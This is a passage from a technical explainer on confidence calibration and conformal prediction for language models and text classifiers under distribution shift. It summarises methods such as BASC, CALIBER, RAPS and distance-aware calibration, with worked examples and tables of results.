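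The second stage comes with a guarantee. With $n$ questions in that stage, the average gap between the confidence and the true rate of agreement shrinks at least as fast as

$$n^{-1/6}\sqrt{\log n}$$

up to a constant factor. At $n = 200$ this expression is 0.95, and halving it takes about 150,000 questions, so it promises little at realistic sizes. It also concerns agreement, not correctness. If a model gives the same wrong answer nine times in ten, BASC will learn to be confident in it. And the guarantee lapses when the questions come from a different distribution.

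Zollo and colleagues tested three kinds of shift. For language, they divided the eight languages of PolyMath, a multilingual maths set, into two groups in four different ways, then calibrated on one group and tested on the other. For maths, they moved between PolyMath and GSM8K. For question answering, they moved between SciQ, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. The table gives ECE:

| Method | Maths, same set | Maths, other set | Questions, same set | Questions, other set | Maths, other languages |
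|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 10.2 | 10.1 | 29.3 | 29.0 | 13.5 |
| Stated percentage | 13.5 | 13.5 | 40.1 | 39.8 | 17.5 |
| BASC-TP | 4.5 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 18.0 | 8.1 |
| BASC-L | 4.6 | 9.5 | 11.9 | 15.7 | 7.6 |
| 100 sampled answers | 3.7 | 3.5 | 14.4 | 14.1 | 4.5 |

Under language shift, BASC-L reduced ECE from 13.5 to 7.6 points. BASC-TP did almost as well, so recalibration alone accounts for most of the improvement. All the math problems came from PolyMath's easiest level, so difficulty probably varied less between languages than between datasets.

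BASC-TP was the best single-answer method on familiar data, but in the maths transfer it did worse than raw token probabilities. The cause is probably the same as in the tests by Ma and colleagues. One of the nine models, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, answered 87% of GSM8K questions correctly but only 46% of PolyMath questions, so a token probability that accompanies reliable answers on one set may not do so on the other. BASC-L can also use other information in the hidden state, which helped, but its advantage over raw token probabilities in that test was less than one point.

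Zollo and colleagues also had BASC-L reject the answers with the lowest confidence scores. Accuracy on the remaining answers rose faster than with token probabilities or stated percentages, at every rejection rate from 5% to 90%. They ran this test only on familiar data, so the results don't show how many answers BASC-L could safely accept after a shift.

### Fine-tuning for less confident answers

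Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that no single temperature suits every subject, and that the model itself should change. Their method, CALM, therefore fine-tunes the model on example answers instead of calibrating it post hoc. The fine-tuning loss has an adjustable scale and offset for each token. At the same time, CALM tunes these scales and offsets to spread out the model's predictions on held-out inputs, which need no labels. This counters overconfidence, but spreading the predictions too much would make the model underconfident.

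They tested four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, many of them about science and medicine. In the out-of-domain test, the training data was Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses. The table gives ECE:

| Model | Unadjusted | Temperature, out of domain | CALM, out of domain | Temperature, matching data | CALM, matching data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
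| Llama-3.1 | 17.8 | 25.1 | 10.5 | 2.2 | 17.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.8 | 9.5 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11.2 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 5.9 | 8.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.5 | 27.4 | 8.2 | 5.6 | 25.3 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration out of domain for two models and worsened it for two others. If Llama was overconfident on these questions, as Jin and colleagues say aligned models usually are, its fitted temperature was probably below 1, which would have increased the overconfidence. Alpaca's free-text responses also differ in format from the test, so this transfer is harder than a change of subject alone.

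CALM improved the calibration of all four models out of domain, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 60% to 52%. The results for Llama and Mistral also varied considerably between training runs. With matching data, plain temperature scaling calibrated every model better than CALM did, so someone who can label a sample of the new questions has little reason to retrain a model to improve calibration.

For free-text answers, Jin and colleagues trained on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA. They measured confidence as the share of sampled answers with the same meaning. CALM lowered average ECE from 8.5 points to 6.7, with nearly all of the gain coming from Vicuna and Mistral. Label smoothing, which usually helped BERT-style classifiers under shift, failed here, with an average ECE of 65 points. The comparison didn't include temperature scaling, so the evidence that CALM transfers better than temperature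 scaling comes only from multiple-choice questions.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced RLCR, which adds the Brier score to the usual reward for correct answers. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The paper reports that RLCR was better calibrated than classifiers trained afterwards to predict correctness, on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

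In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) ask the model for its confidence twice, before it starts reasoning and after it has answered. Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds six times. The target for the early estimate is 0.75 on every attempt, because the outcome of each attempt is still uncertain at that point. The target for the later estimate is 1 on the six successes and 0 on the two failures. Like RLCR, CALIBER changes the model's weights. It needs problems whose answers a program can check, and the training set contained 30,000 maths problems.

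They trained a 7B and a 30B model this way, and tested the later estimate on new problems from the same maths collection and on three other sets. GPQA has difficult multiple-choice science questions, and SimpleQA has short factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier models. The table gives ECE:

| Model and test set | Before | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RLCR | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
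| 7B, maths | 20.8 | 21.1 | 9.2 | 2.8 |
| 7B, GPQA | 41.9 | 60.9 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 27.6 | 31.7 | 16.1 | 8.2 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 72.0 | 78.9 | 54.6 | 29.6 |
| 30B, maths | 13.7 | 16.2 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 30B, GPQA | 24.8 | 40.0 | 13.0 | 2.5 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 29.8 | 41.8 | 14.4 | 11.1 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 88.7 | 94.2 | 43.7 | 39.9 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on maths barely changed calibration on maths but made it much worse on GPQA, so testing only on maths would have missed most of the decline.

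CALIBER did better in every row, but it was still poorly calibrated on SimpleQA, where both models answered only about 5% of questions correctly. Its ECE there was 29.6 for the 7B model and 39.9 for the 30B model. If the models were overconfident throughout, these values imply an average stated confidence of about 35% and 45%, respectively. DCPO-lite, another method in the comparison, had a slightly lower ECE with the 30B model, at 37.4, but was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

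Low ECE didn't always mean useful confidence. On GPQA, the 7B model trained with CALIBER was right 38% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.246. Stating 38% confidence for every answer would have given a better (lower) score of 0.236. On the maths problems, a 30B model trained to state its confidence only before reasoning had an ECE of 2.3 but an AUROC of 51%, so its confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

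Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets to test whether matching them to the right moment matters. On familiar maths problems, the 7B model was calibrated about equally well either way. On the other three sets, swapping the targets increased ECE for both models; the 30B model's ECE on TriviaQA rose from 11 points to 26.

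## Conformal prediction with softmax scores

Temperature scaling changes a classifier's confidence in a single label, whereas conformal prediction outputs a set of labels. The sets are just large enough that a fixed share of them, such as 90%, contain the correct label.

In conformal prediction, coverage means the share of sets that contain the correct label, whereas in selective classification it means the accepted share.

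### From twenty scores to a set of labels

The most common version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain for a classifier with softmax outputs. It takes three steps:

1. Give each of the $n$ calibration examples a score. The usual score is one minus the softmax probability of the correct label, so a high score means the classifier was badly wrong.
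2. Sort the scores and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated share of misses and the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold $\hat{q}$.
3. For each new input, include every label whose score is at most $\hat{q}$, which means every label with a probability of at least $1-\hat{q}$.

Suppose a classifier sorts articles into three topics, and twenty calibration articles have these scores:

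0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.33, 0.40, 0.48, 0.57, 0.68, 0.85

For $\alpha = 0.1$ the position is $\lceil 21 \times 0.9 \rceil = 19$, so the threshold is 0.68. Each set then includes every topic with a probability of at least 0.32:

| Probabilities for sport, business, politics | Set |
|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | sport |
| 0.55, 0.40, 0.05 | sport, business |
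| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | sport, business, politics |

The guarantee follows from the ranks. If the new article is exchangeable with the other twenty, the score of its correct topic is equally likely to land at any of 21 ranks. The set contains the correct topic whenever that rank is 19 or lower, which has a probability of 19/21, or 90.5%. In general,

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

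where $C(X)$ is the set for input $X$ and the upper limit assumes no ties.

The argument holds even when the probabilities are poor, but the sets are larger. If the scores were pure noise, the sets would be random samples of labels, just big enough to reach 90% coverage. With eight or fewer calibration examples, the position in step 2 is greater than $n$, so no threshold is high enough and every set must contain all the labels.

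### What the guarantee averages over

The 90% coverage is an average over the draws of both the calibration set and the new input. An operator usually has only one calibration set, and the true coverage with that set can be above or below the target. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of this coverage, which for twenty calibration examples and $\alpha = 0.1$ is Beta(19, 2). That implies a 7% chance that true coverage is below 80%. With 1,000 examples, true coverage is usually between 88% and 92%.

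Averaging over inputs can hide a group on which the sets always fail. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. If the sets always contain the correct label for A and never for B, coverage is exactly 90%. Without assumptions about the distribution, a method can guarantee 90% coverage for every possible input only if its sets are too large to be useful.

### APS and RAPS

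The score of one minus the softmax probability tends to give too little coverage on hard inputs and too much on easy ones. Romano and colleagues proposed adaptive prediction sets (APS) in 2020 to even this out. If the softmax probabilities were exactly right, a set could take labels from most to least likely until their total reached 0.9. Since they usually aren't right, APS finds the total that gives 90% coverage on the calibration set, which might be 0.93. Its score for label $y$ is

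$$s_{\mathrm{APS}}(x,y) = \rho(x,y) + u\,\pi(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the softmax probability of $y$, $\rho(x,y)$ is the total probability of all labels ranked above it, and $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that smooths the jump from one label to the next.

If the threshold is 0.93 and four labels have probabilities 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, the first two labels always enter the set because their scores can't exceed 0.85. The third has a score of $0.85 + 0.10u$, so it enters 80% of the time, and the fourth never enters.

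Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, found that APS sets can be very large when there are many labels. The order of the least likely labels is mostly noise, so APS sometimes has to go a long way down the list to reach the correct one. Their regularized version, RAPS, adds a penalty to labels far down the list:

$$s_{\mathrm{RAPS}}(x,y) = s_{\mathrm{APS}}(x,y) + \lambda \max\bigl(0,\ \mathrm{rank}(y) - k_{\mathrm{reg}}\bigr)$$

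With $k_{\mathrm{reg}} = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the third label in the example would have 0.1 added to its score, so it would never enter the set at a threshold of 0.93. The penalty also raises some calibration scores, so RAPS needs its own threshold. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 image categories, both methods reached 90% coverage with the same classifier, but APS sets averaged 19.7 labels and RAPS sets averaged 2.0. A two-class sentiment classifier has no long tail of unlikely labels, so RAPS has much less room to improve on APS.

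*Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that APS tends to spread coverage more evenly than other conformal methods. In one ImageNet test, however, APS coverage was 88% for sets with at most one label and 97% for sets with more than 100. A strong RAPS penalty reversed the pattern, with coverage of 93% for sets with at most one label and 83% for sets with four or five.

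### Accepting sets with one label

A natural way to turn conformal prediction into a selective classifier is to accept an input when its set holds exactly one label. Schmaltz points out that the coverage guarantee doesn't carry over to these inputs. Suppose a sentiment classifier has 100 calibration reviews and only ever gives two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Reviews | Correct predictions | Set | Sets with the correct label |
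|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36 | 27 | one label | 27 |
| 0.60 | 64 | 38 | both labels | 64 |

The score is 0.05 for 27 reviews, 0.40 for 38, 0.60 for 26 and 0.95 for 9. For $\alpha = 0.1$ the threshold is the 91st lowest score, 0.60, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.40 to enter the prediction set. Reviews with a confidence of 0.60 get both labels and are always covered, so all the allowed misses can fall on the single-label predictions, which the classifier accepts. If new reviews follow the same pattern, coverage is 91%, above the required 90%, but only 27 of the 36 accepted predictions (75%) are correct.

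The 88% for APS on ImageNet is an imperfect measure of this problem because it includes empty sets, which never contain the true label. Accuracy among sets with exactly one label must have been higher.

Controlling accuracy among accepted inputs requires a different procedure. Angelopoulos and Bates start with the strictest confidence threshold and gradually lower it. At each step they compute an upper confidence limit on the error rate among accepted calibration examples, and they stop before this limit exceeds $\alpha$. As with Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure, the guarantee holds with a chosen probability and only for new inputs from the same distribution as the calibration examples.

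### A separate threshold for each class

Label-conditional conformal prediction computes one threshold per class, using only the calibration examples that truly belong to that class. A new input's set includes label $y$ if its score is at most the threshold for $y$. This guarantees coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ within every class:

$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X) \mid Y = y\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every class } y.$$

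Setting a separate threshold for each class requires more calibration data. For 95% coverage, each class needs at least 19 examples for its threshold to be finite, or 2,850 in total for the 150 intents in CLINC. The guarantee still holds under label shift, because a change in the share of each class doesn't affect the distribution of scores within a class.

In general, this still doesn't control accuracy among one-label sets. Schmaltz describes a special case in which it does. Suppose every class requires a softmax probability above 1/2. Two labels can't both have more than half of the probability, so each set holds one label or none. If the classifier rejects inputs with empty sets, then every covered input is an accepted, correct prediction, and for each class $y$

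$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted},\, Y=y) = \frac{P(Y \in C(X) \mid Y=y)}{P(\text{accepted} \mid Y=y)} \ge 1-\alpha,$$

because the denominator is at most 1. For example, out of 100 negative reviews, 95 might get the set "negative", two might get "positive" and three might get an empty set. Class-conditional accuracy is then 95/97, or 98%.

This case is rare on hard tasks, because the classifier must already assign the correct label a probability above one half for at least 95% of the inputs in every class. The SDM estimator therefore searches for a subset of inputs on which this condition roughly holds.

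Even then, accuracy among inputs given the same predicted label can be poor. Suppose a stream has 9,900 negative reviews and 100 positive ones, and the classifier labels 2% of the negative reviews "positive" along with 95 of the positive ones. Both classes meet the 95% target, but only 95 of the 293 "positive" outputs are correct.

### When the scores move

Without exchangeability, the new score is no longer equally likely to land at each rank. If 15 of the twenty articles in the earlier example are news reports and five are opinion columns scoring 0.27, 0.40, 0.57, 0.68 and 0.85, the threshold of 0.68 covers all of the reports but only four of the five columns. If columns then grow from a quarter of all articles to three quarters, and these rates hold for new articles, coverage drops to 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 80% = 85%, and nothing in the prediction sets shows the drop.

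In an early test on a language model, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023, *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*) applied conformal prediction to LLaMA-13B on 16 subjects from MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. With a 90% target, coverage was close to 90% when they calibrated and tested on the same subject. It was about 83% when they calibrated on high school computer science and tested on business ethics. Coverage fell less between similar subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge. Some calibration sets had as few as 50 questions, so part of the difference may be noise.

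The sets were also barely informative. Even on matching subjects, their average size ranged from 2.4 of the four options for marketing to 3.7 for formal logic. Random sets averaging 3.7 options would contain the correct answer 92.5% of the time.

Softmax scores can change even when the data stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only the softmax temperature and the numerical precision of the weights between calibration and use. They tested eight models with up to about 7 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the models ran at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. Coverage averaged 90.2% when calibration used the same settings and 63.9% when it used different ones. The worst mismatch reduced coverage to 50.8%.

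Low temperatures caused most of the failures, and the twenty-score example suggests why. Suppose the correct topic has a probability of 0.40 and one rival has 0.60. The correct topic's score is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60, which is below the threshold of 0.68, so it enters the set. At a temperature of 0.5, its probability falls to 0.31 and its score rises to 0.69, so it drops out. Refitting a temperature for shifted data therefore requires recomputing the conformal threshold.

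If the settings in use are unknown, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating under each possible setting and keeping the largest threshold. This restores the guarantee for all of those settings, but it makes the prediction sets larger than most settings need.

### Weighting the calibration scores

Under covariate shift, the calibration set still contains useful scores, but in the wrong proportions. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct the proportions with weights. Let $w(x)$ be the density ratio, which is how common input $x$ is in the new data divided by how common it was in the calibration data. Each calibration score gets the weight

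$$p_i(x) = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)}.$$

The new input's score is unknown, so it is treated as infinite and given the remaining weight, $w(x)$ over the same denominator. The threshold is the smallest score at which the weights, added up from the lowest score, reach $1-\alpha$. If every ratio is 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. If the ratios are correct and the relation between input and label hasn't changed, coverage is again at least $1-\alpha$.

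For the articles, the ratio is 0.25/0.75 = 1/3 for a report and 0.75/0.25 = 3 for a column. When the new article is a report, the threshold rises from 0.68 to 0.85. When it is a column, the total weight is 15 × 1/3 + 5 × 3 + 3 = 23, and the infinite score gets 3/23, or 13%. This exceeds the allowed miss rate of 10%, so no finite threshold works and the set must include every topic. With 200 calibration articles in the same pattern, the threshold would be 0.85 for both kinds.

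Weighting thus works as if the calibration set were smaller. A common formula for its effective size is

$$\hat{n} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w(X_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2},$$

which gives about nine for these twenty articles.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aircraft wing noise with five input variables. The method produced ranges of numbers here, but the principle is the same for sets of labels. With a 90% target, ordinary split conformal prediction covered 90.2% of unshifted test points. After they shifted two of the variables, it covered 82.2%. Weighting with the true ratios raised coverage to 90.8%, and weighting with estimated ratios raised it to 91.0%.

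### Why the ratio is hard to estimate for text

Tibshirani and colleagues estimated the ratios by training a second classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones, which requires a batch of new inputs but no labels for them. If this classifier gives $x$ a probability $p$ of being new, then $w(x)$ is proportional to $p/(1-p)$. Even with five variables, one version of the classifier sometimes output a probability of exactly 1, which would make the ratio infinite, so they had to limit its outputs to between 0.01 and 0.99.

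This happens far more easily with text. A classifier can tell electronics reviews from book reviews by words such as "battery" and "chapter", although those words may have little to do with sentiment. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 calibration reviews a 0.01 probability of coming from the new domain, and gives a new review 0.99. The calibration reviews then have a total weight of about 10 and the new review has a weight of 99, so the infinite score gets 91% of the weight and the prediction set includes every label, which satisfies the guarantee but is useless. The ratio is undefined for any kind of new text that never occurs in the calibration distribution.

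Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, propose two changes. They estimate the ratios from 384 numbers that a separate language model produces for each question. They also replace the weight of the new input with the largest weight in the calibration set, so that one extreme ratio can't force every label into the prediction set.

The experiments used 16 open models and a version of MMLU with 17 subjects and six answer options, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs, with a coverage target of 90%. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model fell well short of the target on some pairs, and several had median coverage below 90%. The new method raised the median for all 16 models, mostly by raising coverage on the pairs where it was lowest, and made the prediction sets modestly larger. Most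 of the models were from older families such as Llama-2 and Falcon, and the comparison included no other method designed for shift.

The second change also gives up the exact guarantee. Coverage can fall below 90% by an amount that depends on how much the scores differ between subjects, a difference that nobody can measure without labels for the new questions. With the default setting of Lin and colleagues' method, multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged, so uniformly low weights don't make the method more conservative, although the paper says they do. In the example with 1,000 reviews, all the calibration weights are equal, so the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction when the two kinds of text are easiest to tell apart.

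*Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) estimates only certain averages that depend on the likelihood ratio, instead of estimating the ratio for each input.

### Weights without a ratio, and new labels

When data drift over time, an operator can simply give recent calibration examples more weight. Angelopoulos and Bates state what this guarantees. Let $\epsilon_i$ be the total variation distance between calibration example $i$ and the new one, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that their two distributions give to any event. With normalised weights $\tilde{w}_i$, coverage is at least

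$$1-\alpha-2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde{w}_i\,\epsilon_i.$$

If every distance is 0.05, a 90% coverage target guarantees only about 80% coverage. The formula supports giving recent data more weight, but the distances are unknown in practice, so an operator can't use it to calculate the guaranteed coverage.

A similar bound appears in *C-GRPO* (2026), which calibrates a language model on grade-school maths and tests it on other subjects. Coverage on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond stayed well above the bound, but this is a weak test when the shift is large. For example, if a bound subtracts the distance from the target, even 40% coverage would satisfy it with a target of 88% and a distance of 0.5.

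Labelling some of the new data avoids these problems. Angelopoulos and colleagues recalibrated ImageNet classifiers, without retraining them, on 5,000 images from ImageNet-V2, a newly collected and harder test set. The RAPS sets again contained the true label for about 90% of images, but one classifier's average set size rose from 2.0 labels to 6.2. Recalibration did not make the classifier more accurate on the new images.

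## Corrections that measure how far inputs have moved

A temperature fitted on familiar data can't correct overconfidence that appears only after a shift. But even without labels, an operator can measure how much new inputs differ from familiar ones and lower the model's confidence to match. Some methods make one adjustment for a whole batch, while others adjust each input separately.

### One temperature for a noisy batch

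Zhang and colleagues start from the temperature $T_c$ fitted on clean text and raise it according to a measured shift $s$:

$$T_n = (1+s)\,T_c$$

They call this transferable temperature scaling. They tried two ways of measuring $s$, both of which use only the classifier's output probabilities.

One is based on entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when every label has the same. The shift is the relative increase in entropy from clean to noisy text:

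$$s = \frac{H(p_{\text{noisy}}) - H(p_{\text{clean}})}{H(p_{\text{clean}})}$$

The other is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a general measure of the difference between two distributions. It relies on a kernel $k$, a function that gives two outputs a similarity of 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. With $c, c'$ for outputs on clean text and $n, n'$ for outputs on noisy text,

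$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = E[k(c,c')] + E[k(n,n')] - 2\,E[k(c,n)].$$

If the two distributions are the same, the terms cancel and the MMD is zero.

Zhang and colleagues compute $s$ for each noisy text and its clean original, then average the values over the dataset. Suppose typing errors lower the confidence for a review from 0.95 to 0.70. The entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.61, so $s$ is 2.1 and the temperature triples. With a kernel width of 1, the MMD for the same pair is 0.35, so the temperature rises by only about a third.

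The table gives ECE on noisy text, averaged over four kinds of noise and five intensities, with the average temperature in brackets for the two new versions:

| Task and model | Temperature scaling | Ensemble temperature scaling | Transferable, entropy | Transferable, MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI, BERT | 7.9 | 6.4 | 4.0 (3.51) | 2.7 (2.30) |
| QNLI, RoBERTa | 8.9 | 7.9 | 3.5 (3.20) | 3.4 (2.24) |
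| AG News, BERT | 4.9 | 4.6 | 2.9 (2.53) | 3.9 (1.82) |
| AG News, RoBERTa | 5.1 | 4.5 | 3.2 (2.14) | 3.8 (1.58) |
| Emotion, BERT | 21.2 | 16.4 | 7.6 (2.69) | 15.5 (1.39) |
| Emotion, RoBERTa | 22.4 | 17.7 | 6.8 (2.98) | 16.3 (1.62) |

Ensemble temperature scaling, the strongest existing method in the comparison, mixes the probabilities at three temperatures: a fitted one, 1, and infinity, where every label gets the same probability. Compared with it, the entropy version reduced ECE by about 46%, the average of six reductions ranging from 31% to 62%. The MMD version reduced it by an average of 27%. Ensemble temperature scaling used no noisy text, so the comparison mainly measures the benefit of that extra information.

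The entropy version helped most on Emotion, where plain temperature scaling had barely helped. On QNLI it probably raised BERT's temperature too far, since the lower temperature from MMD gave a lower ECE. The factor $1+s$ is a rule of thumb that worked on these three tasks but has no theoretical justification.

This correction requires a sample of unlabelled text from the shifted source, as does density-ratio weighting for conformal prediction. The benchmark also supplied a clean original for every noisy text, which an operator wouldn't have. An operator could instead compare the average entropy of new texts with that of familiar ones, but this can give a different $s$.

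The entropy version also fails when the classifier is more confident on the new text. The paraphrase classifier from He and colleagues, for example, was more confident on unrelated Wikipedia passages than on the question pairs it was trained for. If its entropy fell from 0.20 to 0.02, $s$ would be −0.9 and the temperature would drop to a tenth of its clean value, which would raise confidence on text that neither label fits. MMD is never negative, so it avoids this failure, but it raises the temperature even when the new inputs are easier to classify.

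Every input in a batch gets the same temperature, so a clean review batched with damaged ones loses confidence too. At BERT's QNLI temperature of 3.51, a prediction needs a margin of 10.3 to reach 0.95 confidence, compared with 2.94 without scaling. Zhang and colleagues report ECE but not how many predictions would still pass such a threshold.

### Learning temperatures from simulated shifts

Cascaded temperature regression replaces the fixed formula with a learned one. In *Domain-Adaptive and Subgroup-Specific Cascaded Temperature Regression for Out-of-Distribution Calibration*, Wang, Chen and Su (2024) alter a labelled set of validation images in many ways to create shifted datasets with known labels. They train a small network to predict suitable temperatures from the averages and variances of a dataset's confidences, so a new batch needs no labels. The network first predicts one temperature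 for each predicted class, then one for each of ten confidence levels.

The tests of the method used only images. On a corrupted version of a newer CIFAR-10 test set, ECE was 37.6 without calibration and 27.9 with temperature scaling. Fitting a single temperature on altered validation images lowered it to 17.0, and the cascaded method lowered it to 6.3. When a classifier trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers, the single temperature gave a lower ECE (0.8) than the cascaded method (5.0). An operator could similarly add typing errors to validation text, but simulating a new genre or topic is much harder.

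### Shrinking confidence with distance

A batch-wide temperature applies the same scaling to damaged and clean reviews in a batch. Gasparin and Detommaso therefore propose distance-aware calibration, which corrects each input separately using its distance $d$ from the training data.

The derivation assumes that beyond some distance, an input no longer belongs to the familiar domain. Nobody knows that distance, so they treat it as random, with an exponential distribution that has rate $\varphi$. The probability that an input at distance $d$ is still familiar is then $e^{-\varphi d}$. If the input is familiar, the model's probabilities apply. If it isn't, each of the $K$ labels gets a probability of $1/K$. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

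$$p(y) = p_{\text{model}}(y)\,e^{-\varphi d} + \frac{1}{K}\bigl(1-e^{-\varphi d}\bigr).$$

Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) justify the $1/K$ in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* by proving that equal probabilities minimise the worst possible loss when a model has no information about the label. With two labels, a probability of 0.5 gives a log-loss of 0.69 whichever label is correct, while a confidence of 0.99 gives 4.6 if the prediction is wrong. They acknowledge that equal probabilities are conservative, because an unfamiliar input may closely resemble a known class.

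For two classes and a raw confidence of 0.99, the formula gives:

| $\varphi d$ | Weight on the model | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.52 |

Subtracting $1/K$ from both sides shows what the correction does:

$$p(y) - \frac{1}{K} = e^{-\varphi d}\Bigl(p_{\text{model}}(y) - \frac{1}{K}\Bigr)$$

Every probability moves towards $1/K$ by the same proportion, so the predicted label stays the same. The predicted label's probability is never below $1/K$, so the correction can lower confidence but never raise it. If the model was already underconfident, as Šuppa and Kopčan's Qwen model was on MASSIVE, the correction makes its calibration worse. A temperature below 1 would help in that case, but the best this method can do is set $\varphi$ to zero.

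The formula also limits which inputs a selective classifier can accept. With two classes and a threshold of 0.95, the classifier must reject every input for which $\varphi d$ exceeds 0.105, even if the raw confidence is 1. The share of inputs it accepts therefore depends heavily on the choice of $\varphi$.

For $d$, Gasparin and Detommaso use a nearest-neighbour distance between the final hidden state of the new input and those of the training examples. This requires access to the training data and storage for its hidden states, which is about 1.7 gigabytes for SNLI's 549,367 training examples at 768 numbers each. They also tried two distances that assume the hidden states follow bell-shaped distributions, and both led to worse calibration on noisy text.

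### Fitting the rate

A calibration set of only familiar inputs can't determine how fast confidence should fall on unfamiliar ones. Gasparin and Detommaso therefore add about 1,000 out-of-distribution examples, which need no labels and can come from an unrelated task. For a film-review classifier, they used examples from CLINC, a dataset of requests to a digital assistant.

Each candidate value of $\varphi$ is judged by ECE on familiar examples and by how well confidence separates familiar examples from OOD ones. A larger $\varphi$ can improve the separation, but it eventually lowers confidence on familiar examples too much. The Kneedle algorithm picks the point beyond which more separation worsens calibration too much.

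This procedure does not ensure that predictions with a corrected confidence of 0.80 are right 80% of the time on shifted data. Fitting the correction to achieve this would require labelled examples of the same task from another domain, which are much harder to collect.

The choice of OOD examples matters somewhat, and IMDb reviews gave the worst and least stable results. This is unsurprising for a classifier trained on SST-2's film reviews, because the fit has to separate two very similar kinds of text. But similarity can't be the whole explanation, because IMDb also gave the most variable results for a classifier of forum posts. With every source of OOD examples tested, the method still had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on heavily corrupted text.

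### Results on noisy and unfamiliar text

Gasparin and Detommaso give the sentence "simple in form but rich with human events" as an example. The uncorrected model labels it correctly with confidence 1.00. After four typing errors, the model switches to the wrong label, still with confidence 1.00. The correction lowers these confidences to 0.99 and 0.58. By the formula, $\varphi d$ is about 0.02 for the clean sentence and 1.8 for the one with errors, which is therefore dozens of times farther from the training data.

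The noise results for whole test sets appear only as plots. Distance-aware calibration had a lower ECE on noisy text than both temperature scaling and SNGP, a method that builds distance into the network by retraining it. The advantage was larger at noise levels above the lowest.

For shifts between datasets, they give figures. Each cell shows ECE on familiar data, then on shifted data:

| Method | QQP / TwitterPPDB, BERT | QQP / TwitterPPDB, RoBERTa | SNLI / MNLI, BERT | SNLI / MNLI, RoBERTa |
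|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 5.6 / 11.3 | 6.4 / 12.4 | 5.0 / 13.6 | 4.9 / 11.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.8 / 7.5 | 2.6 / 8.7 | 1.5 / 6.2 | 1.0 / 4.5 |
| SNGP | 8.6 / 12.8 | 6.4 / 12.5 | 4.9 / 14.7 | 5.8 / 12.7 |
| Distance-aware | 2.1 / 3.8 | 1.6 / 4.4 | 2.7 / 2.8 | 2.6 / 6.6 |

Distance-aware calibration had the lowest ECE on three of the four shifted tests. The exception was RoBERTa on MNLI, where temperature scaling did better. Temperature scaling was also better on familiar data in three of the four cases. The improvement on TwitterPPDB, which defines a paraphrase differently, is weaker evidence because a method that lowered confidence everywhere would also reduce ECE there, without detecting unfamiliar text.

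The results on OOD detection are more mixed. The next table gives the share of OOD inputs that each method accepts at the threshold that keeps 95% of familiar inputs, so lower is better:

| Method | CLINC, BERT | CLINC, RoBERTa | IMDb / SST-2, BERT | IMDb / SST-2, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 13.6% | 24.3% | 62.5% | 55.9% |
| Temperature scaling | 12.5% | 27.7% | 62.5% | 55.9% |
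| SNGP | 13.7% | 13.4% | 35.9% | 34.6% |
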